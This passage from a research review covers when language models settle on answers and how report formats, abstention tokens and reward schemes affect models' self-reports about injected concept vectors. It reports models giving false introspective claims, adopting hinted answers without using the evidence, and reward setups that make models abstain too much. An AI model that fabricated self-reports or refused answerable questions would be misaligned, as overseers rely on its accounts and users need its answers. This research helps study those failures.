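They then cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final replies from each point. They measured disagreement among the replies as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that refuse. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the replies agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model. For comparison, a 95–5 split gives 0.19.

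The rest of the reasoning can still look like deliberation. In 15% to 34% of the passages, the text swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. The researchers sampled 100 replies from before and after each swing, and found no significant change in the outcome for 71% to 92% of the swings. The other swings nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. So the written reasoning can change these decisions but rarely does. The models were of moderate size, and many of the requests may have been clear enough to need no deliberation.

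### When reasoning stops affecting the answer

Hard problems are a better test because the model can't answer them at sight. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied three reasoning models on maths, logic and science problems, and left out the problems that a model could solve with no reasoning. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, added a phrase that forces an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever it answered after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

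$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

In gpt-oss-20b, the biggest rise was typically 4.6 times the second biggest, so the answer tends to arrive in one step. The timing depends a lot on the model. Gemma 4 26B usually reached its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

To check that the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because in the first case they also removed everything after the boundary, where the model might have caught the error. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text can still affect the answer, though it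 usually doesn't.

How sure the text sounds is a poor guide to whether the answer is still open. Before the boundary, the models often reached a confident guess, then dropped it for another. After the boundary, many sentences began with hedges even though the forced answer no longer changed.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes a model settle early. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, point to the difficulty of the question. On questions that mostly require recall, their probe could read DeepSeek-R1's answer from its activations almost from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved at about the same rate as that of an outside model that read only the text. Scalena and colleagues find that the choice of model matters more than the task. The two results are compatible, because Scalena and colleagues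 left out problems that a model can solve immediately, which removes many of the easy cases that Boppana and colleagues' finding depends on.

Forcing an answer can also give a misleading picture of what the model was going to say. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after the first 10%. On 70% of problems, the model reached the right answer in at least three quarters of samples when allowed to continue freely, but when forced to answer immediately, it was right on only 34% of problems. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, the forced answer was 50, while all eight free continuations reached the correct answer, −50.

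Wang and Zhu take this to mean that the model has the answer before it can state it. But a free continuation also lets the model finish working out the answer, so the result may only mean that its first few steps were leading toward the right one. Either way, a wrong answer that the model was forced to give doesn't show that it had settled on that answer. The same caution applies to a prefill that makes a model name an injected thought. A model that writes "apple" after such a prefill might still have written something else if given more room before answering.

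### Settling early and settling too soon

Some wrong answers don't settle until the end. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) measured a model's uncertainty about each token it wrote to predict whether its final answer would be wrong. In what they call committed failure, measurements from the opening stretch of the reasoning predict the error better than measurements from the whole text. In persistent uncertainty, the prediction keeps improving up to the end. They classified 14 of the 23 combinations of models and tasks they tested as committed failure and nine as persistent uncertainty.

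The evidence for this division is fairly weak, because although the researchers' predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, 14 of those 20 were the committed failures, which they had classified by the same advantage they were testing for. The average advantage of the opening stretch was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a model that has committed to a wrong answer may repeat it each time someone asks, such as by saying "apple" whatever the injection. Agreement between its replies therefore isn't evidence that the answer is right.

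*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) is about agents, which are models that search for information and act over many steps. It calls an agent's decision premature only if the agent settles on it before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its path, so an early or wrong decision is not necessarily premature.

Researchers ran a Llama 3.1 70B agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal states across runs. When the states were similar at the fourth step, the runs also tended to take a similar number of steps overall, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation in the number of steps. Much of this was because the runs had retrieved the same documents, and the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for overlap in the retrieved text. The states were also about as similar on questions the agent kept getting wrong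 as on those it usually got right. The researchers never observed an agent rejecting a correction, so they don't claim to have shown premature commitment.

By their standard, most of the commitments in the even-or-odd task weren't premature, since the model had already worked out the total. In the comparison task, the model often settled on right answers before writing the first sum, but those commitments weren't premature either, because the sums would only have confirmed them. The eight wrong answers are harder to classify, because the model typically settled on them around the middle of the reply or later, when it may already have used much of the evidence it was going to get.

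Hints provide another example. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems with a hint that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was correct. When a model was right with the hint but wrong without it, its confidence tended to be high from the start of the reasoning, whereas confidence rose gradually when the model solved the problem itself. The model had settled on the hinted answer without using the evidence in the problem. An early rise in confidence can therefore be a warning sign, although on an easy question it may just mean that the model knows the answer. The researchers also used the timing of this rise to score replies, to favour reasoning that the model actually relies on.

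### What carries over to self-reports

The main objection to applying these findings to self-reports is that they mostly concern answers to tasks. A maths problem is complete before the model starts to reply, and anything new comes from the model's own working, whereas an injected vector usually keeps influencing the model throughout its reply. Self-reports also usually have no short list of possible answers.

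The evidence from injected concepts partly fits this view, since detection does seem to be settled early. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately said that it noticed an injected thought. It hadn't yet written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the detection must have come from its activations.

Correct names don't seem to be settled that early. In one version of their experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen3-235B then named the right concept much less often, though it still detected injections about as well. If the name had been fixed before the model began to write, stopping the injection then should have made little difference. The models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report injections are different, since they can name a concept almost immediately after the injection has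 stopped.

Wrong names might still be fixed early. Lederman and Mahowald found that when they told Qwen to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. When they used the injection prompt without injecting anything, the probability of "apple" never rose above 0.014% at any layer, so the word doesn't seem to be fixed from the start. But this is weak evidence, because a reply would normally open with something like "I" or "Yes", and "apple" could already be fixed as a later word without being likely as the next one.

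The model could arrive at "apple" in two ways, and delay might help in only one of them. The injection might disturb the model in a way that makes "apple" the likely answer from the start, in which case writing forty more words first wouldn't help. Or the model might detect something, write that it has detected a thought, and only then fall back on a stock noun because the sentence requires one. The commitment would then come just before the word, and a format that doesn't yet require a noun could prevent it.

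I expect the general lessons to carry over to self-reports better than the numbers. The lessons are that a stable preference for a name isn't evidence that the name is right, and that tentative wording isn't evidence that the model is still deciding. There is no reason to think that self-reports settle 17 tokens before the answer or after 20% of the reasoning.

### An experiment on injected concepts

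The log-odds method could test this directly. The prefill test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* makes a model name an injected concept at one fixed point. Researchers could instead score the possible names after every token:

1. They inject a concept $c$ while the model reads the prompt and stop before it replies. They also run trials with no injection.
2. The model writes forty words on an unrelated subject and then names the concept. In other trials it names the concept at once. The unrelated subject makes it harder for the model to leave itself clues.
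3. After every token, the researchers score the endings "The thought is about $c$" and "The thought is about apple", along with a range of other names. They also let the model continue freely from some of these points, in case the forced ending itself produces the default guess.
4. In some trials they briefly inject a second concept partway through the forty words.

For the first concept and "apple", the log-odds are

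$$\delta_t=S_t(c)-S_t(\text{apple})$$

and the contribution of the injection is

$$E_t=\delta_t^{\text{injected}}-\delta_t^{\text{not injected}}$$

The first quantity shows which of the two names the model favours, and the second shows how far the injection has moved the model towards the correct name. With more than two names, the commitment time would depend on the margin between the top name and the runner-up. The arithmetic study left this extension for later work.

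If $E_t$ stays near zero, the model isn't using any content from the injection, so a delay wouldn't help. If $E_t$ is clearly positive but "apple" is still the top answer, some content is affecting the model's preferences, but too weakly to decide the name. That would fit the view that content is held back, and a different prompt might help more than a delay.

The second injection tests whether the name can still be changed. If the model favours "apple" from the first token, and an injection that would have changed the name if made during the prompt no longer changes it at token 30, that would be good evidence that the name was fixed before the model wrote it. It would also be an example of a rejected correction, which Mehta and Datta didn't observe.

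A late injection might also change the name just by pushing the model towards a word. To guard against this, the researchers could end the injection well before the model gives the name and have the model choose a number from a shuffled list, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. If the choice still followed the second concept, the model's preference must still have been able to change when that concept was injected, even if the first forty words had made no difference on their own.

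## Report formats that let a model say less, or say it later

A hedging format is a required form of report that lets the model omit a noun or give it later. If a model says "apple" only because its sentence needs a noun, such a format should prevent the mistake. But it also makes false claims easier, because a model that can report "something vague about nature" on every trial will rarely look badly wrong.

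Hedging formats differ in what they let the model put off or leave out. The sample reports below are invented, and the injected concept is always "algorithms":

| Format | What the model can put off or leave out | Sample report | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection first | The name | "I detect something, but I can't tell what it is." | Injected concepts |
| Category first | The specific word | "It has to do with computing. My best word for it is 'software'." | Factual questions, and a handful of injections |
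| Several candidates | The choice of one name | "Apple 40%, algorithms 25%, recipes 10%, something else 25%." | Factual questions |
| Choice from a list | Finding the word unaided | "Number 6", where line 6 reads "algorithms" | Injected concepts |
| Strength | The content | "The second injection was stronger." | Injected concepts |
| Position | The content | "The injection was in sentence 4." | Injected concepts |

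### Asking for detection without a name

Sometimes there is no correct name to give. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't stand for any known concept. The model detected them on 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were large. He suspects that models make up the meanings they give for such vectors, but says the detection may still be genuine. A report format that requires a name would turn such a detection into a false report. Models sometimes leave out the name without being told they may, and Lederman and Mahowald put these vague replies in a separate category.

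In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues compared seven versions of the introspection prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, with the same injections each time:

| Version | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives a 50% chance of injection and asks whether the model detects a thought | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
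| Skeptical | Gives a 20% chance, though the real rate is 50%, and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a rigid form, "Detection: Yes/No" | Suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Unprompted | Doesn't mention injection and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Less detection, more false positives |
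| Hints | Describes injections as "strong associations" and "on the tip of your tongue" | Less detection, more false positives |

The anti-reward version is the closest to a detection-only report. The models kept detecting injections even when they would be penalized for naming a concept, which agrees with Lindsey's evidence that models don't report detections just so they can say the injected word.

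The rigid form shows that a shorter answer isn't always safer. Macar and colleagues take the difference between the two models as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models, but two models are too few to show that size is the reason. The form may also matter because it requires an answer that opens with yes or no, while Gemma tends to work up to a detection when it can write freely. With "trees" injected, one free-form reply opened with "Okay, wow!" and two more excited sentences before it got to "I do detect something".

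The hints probably did harm because they describe something a model can always find. Any prompt sets off associations, so a model that looks for a word on the tip of its tongue will find one. But a vague question can work for some models. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best detection by asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether some concept seemed salient.

Even the trial number can produce a false report. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and had no false positives, but found that "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect apples. Gemma also made false claims when they asked it to write a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. So a new format needs its own control trials, even if it differs from a tested one only in seemingly irrelevant details.

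Changing the tone doesn't help either. Macar and colleagues found no benefit from training models to sound tentative, and training them to prefer emotional language sharply increased false positives.

### Making the model give a name

To measure the forced identification rate, Macar and colleagues prefill the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", which commits the model to reporting a detection. They then count how often it names the injected concept or a closely related one.

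This prefill recovers names that the model would not otherwise give. In the experiments on Gemma's gates, the model named the concept in 57.7% of trials when the prefill forced it to answer, but it detected only 39.5% of injections when it answered freely.

But the rate doesn't measure introspection on its own. As the researchers inject concepts closer to the output, forced identification rises, while detection peaks in the middle layers. We would expect this pattern if late injections simply push the model towards a word. The AI model that grades the replies also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a model that admits it can't tell would get the same score as one that falls back on "apple".

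The prefill would be more informative if it ended after "Yes, I detect an injected thought", because the model would then be committed to reporting a detection but not to supplying a noun. If "apple" became rarer while correct names stayed as common, that would be good evidence that the original prefill's unfinished sentence causes the default guess.

Like Lindsey, Macar and colleagues count a free reply as a success only if the model has claimed a detection by the time it names the concept. A reply like Lindsey's "amphitheaters" example fails because it mentions the concept first. The rule makes the measure stricter, but a model can still name the wrong concept right after a correct detection.

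### Reporting strength or position

Requiring a number as the answer prevents the model from naming a concept, such as "apple". In one such test, researchers inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask the model which injection is stronger. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answers correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It can also identify which of ten sentences received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy. Yet when asked whether there was an injection at all, it shows only a general shift towards answering "yes". So a model can fail a yes-or-no question about an injection and still have usable information about it. These successes are limited to injections in the first few layers. For injections in layers 11 to 20, the model identifies the sentence no better than chance.

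In the position task that Zou and colleagues use, models can also answer "none". This makes false positives visible, and they depend heavily on how the researchers label the positions:

| Model | Labels | Right position, with injection | Right "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Digits in order | 84.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Number words, shuffled | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Digits in order | 71.6% | 70.0% |
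| Llama-3.1-8B | Digits, shuffled | 35.7% | 13.3% |

When the digits were shuffled, Llama reported an injection on 26 of the 30 prompts that had none. Shuffling stops a model from succeeding through a fixed link between a position and a label, but it also makes the form harder to fill in, and small models seem to respond by picking a position anyway. The same could happen with a shuffled list of concepts.

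Zou and colleagues found that models could hardly ever report the position of an injected random vector of the same size as the concept vectors. Gemma never located one in 180,000 trials. The researchers conclude that the models respond to what was injected and not merely to the disturbance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because they selected the 300 concepts that each model located best from a large vocabulary, but did not select among the random vectors. Either way, a model that locates an injection well may still be poor at identifying its content.

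### Separating thoughts from what the model sees

*Did I See It or Think It?* tests a form with three fields. A vision-language model is given an image and fills in SEEN with the main object, INJECTED with yes or no, and THOUGHT with the injected concept. For a picture of a laptop with "airplane" injected, one good answer was "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". The form lets the researchers check whether the model can name the concept and whether it can report that the concept didn't come from the image.

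In 34.7% of injected trials with a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection, named the concept and didn't claim to see it. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When asked under the same steering for the first word that came to mind, with no mention of injected thoughts, it gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% in the full form. The question about thoughts therefore elicited the concept far more often than steering towards the word did on its own.

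When the researchers put INJECTED before SEEN, the success rate fell from 34.7% to zero. To test whether the model just needed more time under the injection, they made it write 2, 6 or 11 tokens before it answered INJECTED, but success stayed at 0.7%. This is direct evidence that a few extra words are not enough. Because the same Gemma model had trouble with the rigid yes/no form, the result also makes a lack of opening words a less likely reason for that trouble.

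The concept was still available to the model, but a default "no" kept the model from reporting it. When the researchers added a direction that favours "yes" at a later layer, Gemma reported an injection in 80% of trials in this field order and got everything right in 38.7%. But with the original field order, the same direction produced false positives in up to 83% of trials without an injection, and the model invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

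It isn't clear why asking about the image first helps. Perhaps writing "nothing" for a blank image gives the model something to contrast the injected concept with. The benefit also depends on the layer where the researchers inject the concept. When they injected it four layers earlier, the success rate was only 8.0% with SEEN first, while the rate with INJECTED first stayed at 5.3%.

The SEEN field allows another error, in which the model reports the injected concept as a visible object. Gemma did this in 22.7% of trials with the grey image. Without a sentence explaining that injected thoughts are separate from the image, the rate rose to 65%, and full success fell to 10.0%. When the image showed an unrelated object, full success fell to 2.7%. With a paraphrased prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the object pictures shown without an injection, usually naming an association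 with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple.

Of the five models that could be compared this way, only Gemma did better in this form than steering alone would explain. So the result shows that field order can matter a great deal, but not that SEEN should generally come first.

### Field order when the model has something to work out

Outside self-reports, it often helps to put reasoning before the answer. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort text into made-up categories and return the result in JSON, a standard format with named fields. Adding a required reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 percentage points where there was room to improve. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) describes the underlying problem as premature serialisation, making a model fill in a form before it has finished reasoning. On maths problems, performance recovered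 whenever the model could reason freely first.

A model can also commit too soon in a free-form reply. In *The Format Tax* (2026), some models began logic puzzles by drawing a table and filling it in before they had worked through the clues. A JSON form with a reasoning field prevented this, and accuracy rose by 4 to 13% for two of the models, but such gains appeared in only a few of the cases tested. The effect of putting the explanation first also varies between models. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), it was strong for the vision-language model LLaVA, and answers became harder to extract unless the researchers had fine-tuned the model.

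These results don't transfer directly to injected concepts. In a logic puzzle, the reasoning field lets the model use clues in the prompt. The prompt contains no clues to an injected concept, so a reasoning field mostly lets the model write hints for itself.

The descriptions attached to the fields also affect a model's answers. When Lin gave the fields incorrect definitions that contradicted the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7%. A field described as "the injected thought" could likewise suggest to the model that a thought was injected, even if the prompt says that half the trials are controls.

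### Asking what could have changed an answer, and what did

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) compares the effects of order and wording on a different kind of self-report, a model's account of what influenced its answer. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30 numerical estimates, such as the population of Senegal. Each prompt included a misleading figure attributed to "some sources", usually about three times too high or too low. The models had to list anything in the prompt that could bias the estimate, either before or after giving it. Before running the test, the researchers preregistered their prediction that the models would mention the misleading figure more often when they made the list first.

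When asked what could bias their estimates, the models listed the misleading figure in 100% of trials if the list came before the estimate and 99.4% if it came after. They did so even where the figure had made no measurable difference to their estimates. These answers were still true, because the figure could have biased an estimate. So the researchers ran a second preregistered test in which they asked only for things that had actually changed the estimate. The rates fell to 8.9% before the estimate and 5.0% after it.

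Under the new wording, the reports also gave some information about the model's own answer. The model mentioned the misleading figure in 10 of the 24 trials where its estimate had moved at least 15% towards that figure, and in 15 of the other 336 trials.

This is a small study of one kind of bias in two models from the same company, and its reviewers were AI agents. The misleading figure clearly shifted a model's typical estimate for only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and question, and in seven of those the model repeated the figure. The question and the scoring rule both became stricter at the same time. When the researchers applied the old rule to a sample of the new replies, 42% to 79% still counted as mentioning the figure, depending on the group. So the new wording reduced mentions of the figure, but by less than the drop from 100% to under 10% suggests.

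The evidence on order is weaker still. Rates were so close to 100% under one wording and to zero under the other that any effect of order would have been hard to see. It also makes sense that order would matter less here than in the test with images, because the model can read the misleading figure in the prompt at any time, whereas an injected concept isn't written anywhere.

For injected concepts, the equivalent of "could bias" is a question like "Could something have influenced your thoughts?" The honest answer to that is always yes, so a useful format has to include a question like "Did something influence your thoughts?" instead.

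### Coarser answers and several candidates

A model that isn't sure of the exact answer to a factual question can often give a less specific one. If its guesses at a date disagree about the day but agree about the year, it can give the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to do this. The researchers sample several answers from each model, look for the level of detail at which they agree, and check whether the model recognises answers supplied at different levels. They then fine-tune the model to answer at a level its knowledge supports. The three smaller models did better than their untrained versions, even on types of fact that weren't in the training data.

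The method would need to change for injected concepts, because it would teach a model that says "apple" on every trial to keep saying it. Researchers know which concept they injected, so they could instead check each level of detail against the right answer.

It is also unclear whether a category is easier to report than a name. A vector for "algorithms" may push a model towards that one word without making its category, "computing", any more likely. In small tests by Thompson and colleagues, a model trained to name injected concepts still made mistakes about whether they were living things. A model whose default guess is "apple" may also default to the category "food", which will sometimes be right by luck.

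A list of candidates avoids some of these problems because the model doesn't have to choose between the default guess and the right name. *I-CALM* (2026) includes two prompts that were written for factual questions but could be adapted. One tells the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know, then give its best guess. The other also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. With the first prompt, a model asked about an injection could report "I don't know. Best guess: apple", which records the guess without presenting it as a finding.

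The order of the list may matter, since the model writes the candidates one at a time and each can influence the next. Researchers also need to compare the probabilities with those from other injections. If a model gives "algorithms" 25% when that is the injected concept and 1% otherwise, the 25% is good evidence, even if "apple" always comes first with 40%.

A model may also make better use of what it knows when researchers supply the candidate answers. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a LessWrong post, several models that had failed to act on their own confidence in short factual answers succeeded once the questions were multiple choice. The shuffled list that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used does something similar for injected concepts. This works only if the list includes the right concept. Researchers can easily ensure that in an experiment, but they don't know what to list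 if someone else has tampered with a model. The model would then need to be able to answer "none of these" as well as "no injection".

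## Abstention tokens and taking back a wrong name

A model that chooses from a list can pick "none of these", but in free text it has no such option and nearly always writes a noun after "The thought is about". An abstention token is an extra vocabulary item. Researchers train the model to give it probability when the model would otherwise answer wrongly, so the token could take the noun's place. Once the model has written a wrong noun, it can only take it back.

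### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token called [IDK] to several small language models and continued training them on general text. Normally, the training target at each step puts all its weight on the token that actually comes next. When a model's top choice was wrong, the researchers moved part of that weight to [IDK]:

$$\text{target}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{IDK}},\qquad \lambda=\Pi\left(1-\frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

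Here $\mathbf{y}$ puts all the weight on the correct token and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{IDK}}$ puts it all on [IDK]. The constant $\Pi$, set to ½, limits how much weight can move to [IDK].

Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "Germany" at 60% and "France" at 15%. Then $\lambda$ is ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so the target gives 62.5% to "France", 37.5% to [IDK] and nothing to "Germany". When the model's top choice is right, $\lambda$ is zero, and an extra penalty discourages [IDK].

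Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ an uncertainty factor, but it is also large when the model is confidently wrong. If "apple" had a probability of 90% and the correct "algorithms" had 1%, $\lambda$ would be 0.49, almost its maximum. That makes the method promising for default guesses, which a simple confidence threshold would accept. But the model can only learn to use the token in such cases if its activations differ between bad guesses and good ones.

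Mistral-7B, the largest model trained, originally got 52.0% of TriviaQA questions right. After training, 72.5% of its answers were right (its precision), and it still got 52.0% of all the questions right (its recall), so it answered about 72% of them. On PopQA, another factual test, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but recall fell to 20.5%. The model answered only about a quarter of the PopQA questions and lost over two fifths of its right answers.

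A method that needs no training did almost as well. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and abstains unless more than half agree. Its recall was about the same, and its precision was 68.5% on TriviaQA and 68.7% on PopQA. But it wouldn't catch a default guess that the model repeats every time.

A model can also abstain too early. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a similar token worked better at the end of a reply than at the beginning. At the beginning, the model had to decide whether to abstain before writing an answer, and it couldn't reverse the decision. At the end, the token's probability stayed near zero until the model had written most of the reply. In a self-report, however, a token at the end comes after the model has already written the wrong name.

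Other designs let a model abstain partway through a reply. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a token that can end the reply at any step, and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains models to write an uncertainty marker during their reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for not answering

Much of the work since 2025 uses reinforcement learning, which scores whole replies and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model can abstain in ordinary words. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Its algorithm samples several replies to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If one reply abstains and another is wrong, this reward favours the abstention, whereas a reward that gave both −1 would treat them the same.

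The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents to consult, averaged over four tests:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 for right, −1 for anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the reward that ignores abstention, the three-way reward lowered the rate of wrong answers by 29 percentage points and the rate of right answers by 8. Other methods lost more right answers. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. Without documents, it then abstained on 79% of questions, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%.

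*KARL* (2026) reports that the three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much early in training and then stop learning. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

This is a particular risk for injected concepts, because correct names are rare. If a model names a concept correctly 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight replies will contain no correct name. The model might learn to stop naming concepts before it has learned to name them well. It would probably be safer to start with a model that can already name them, such as those Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained.

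Adjusting the reward for abstaining can also help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the reward is larger for questions the model is unlikely to get right, and it falls if the model starts refusing too often.

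Abstention training may also stop a model from filling gaps with assumptions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a geometry problem with missing information. The original model assumed a standard version of the problem, chose a radius and started calculating. After training, it checked what was missing and abstained. A model makes a similar mistake when it detects something and writes "apple", because it fills a gap with whatever usually goes there.

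A model can abstain more often without recognising that it is uncertain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), researchers gave models logic problems with an extra answer option, "Unknown". When they replaced it with a random word such as "Triangular", the models chose that word almost as often. Tests of an abstention token should therefore compare it with a meaningless extra token.

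### When withholding a name pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p>t$, so the model should name a concept only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) writes the penalty as $\lambda$ and gets the same rule, with a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. In *TruthRL*, the penalty is 1, so the threshold is ½.

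In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% of injections at layer 30 and named 12.9% correctly. About 41% of its detections therefore came with a right name. If every other detection came with a wrong name, naming something each time would score as follows:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong name | Average score per detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
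| 0.50 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.37 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −4.93 |

Withholding the name always scores 0. So when a wrong name loses as many points as a right one gains, answering "something was injected, content unknown" is better than always giving a name.

Some of the other detections were vague and named nothing. If more than about 19% of detections were vague, most of the names Llama gave would be right and worth keeping. But a rule of always naming would also make Llama guess in the vague cases. It would beat withholding only if those guesses raised the share of right names from 41% to over 50%, which seems unlikely.

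The result is clearer for Qwen3-235B. At layer 30, where it detected the most injections, it gave the right name in at most about 26% of its detections.

Applying the rule to each name separately would be better still. "Apple" wasn't among the 821 concepts that Lederman and Mahowald injected, so it could count as right only when the grader accepted it as related to the injected concept, such as "fruit". Withholding "apple" would remove about three quarters of Qwen's wrong names and hardly any right ones. For Llama, "apple" made up only 21.3% of the wrong names. If that share also holds at layer 30, and none of the detections were vague, 47% of the remaining names would be right, still just under half. If someone did inject "apple", the ban would prevent the model from naming it correctly.

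### One token for two claims

When a model reports an injected thought, it makes two claims, that something was injected and what it was. If it replaces the whole report with a single "I don't know", it withdraws both claims, even if it has good grounds for the first.

Llama made no false claims in 50 control trials, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. If half of all trials contain an injection, at least 84% of its detection claims at layer 30 should be right, compared with 41% of the names it gives. With a threshold of 75%, the best report would therefore claim a detection and withhold the name. A model with only one abstention token can't do this, so it has to either withhold the detection as well or include an unreliable name.

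The detection claim may also need its own way to abstain. If only 1% of conversations contained an injection and the false positive rate really were 6%, about 95% of detection claims would be false. Some models also have no basis for the claim. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B shifted towards "yes" on the detection question, but the same shift on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" explained all of it.

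*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or just react to an irregularity and then report it. If they are just reacting, "something is irregular" would be more accurate than "I detect an injected thought".

A better design would have one token for "I can't tell whether anything was injected" and another, used only after the model claims a detection, for "I can't tell what it was". No published study seems to have trained either kind of abstention token on injected concepts. The closest work is by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who score detection and naming separately, but the replies they train on name a concept after reporting a detection.

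Researchers could adapt the [IDK] method by changing the training target only at the point where the model should name the concept. The model would then learn to claim a detection on every injected trial and to use the second token when its top name is wrong. Training would need control trials so that the model doesn't learn to claim a detection every time, and the test would need concepts that weren't used in training.

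### The "amphitheaters" correction

A model that has committed to a wrong report can still correct it. In Lindsey's "amphitheaters" example, Claude Opus 4.1 did so unprompted. After writing "my typical amphitheaters" in the middle of a denial, it broke off with "wait, that's odd" and reversed the denial, explaining that the word had appeared "in an unusual way", unrelated to the conversation. The final report is right on both counts, but the model could have inferred it from its own strange sentence.

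There is some evidence that an odd word in the text can help a model identify an injected concept without being enough by itself to make the model imagine an injection. Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of a concept, such as "Bread". When they injected nothing, neither of their models ever claimed to detect a thought. When they did inject the concept, the word helped a lot with naming it. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6.1% to 23.8%.

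But in the "amphitheaters" case, the model corrected a wrong denial. A wrong name is harder to notice, because "The thought is about apple" reads normally, while "My typical amphitheaters" makes no sense. The model would need some sign other than the text that "apple" was wrong.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests where that sign might come from. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into its activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to check a word against its earlier internal state. This check might not catch "apple", though, because the model produced that word itself.

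### Confidence that forms after the answer

A model may be able to judge an answer better once it has written it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence in an answer. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the request can't affect what the model computes at the line break.

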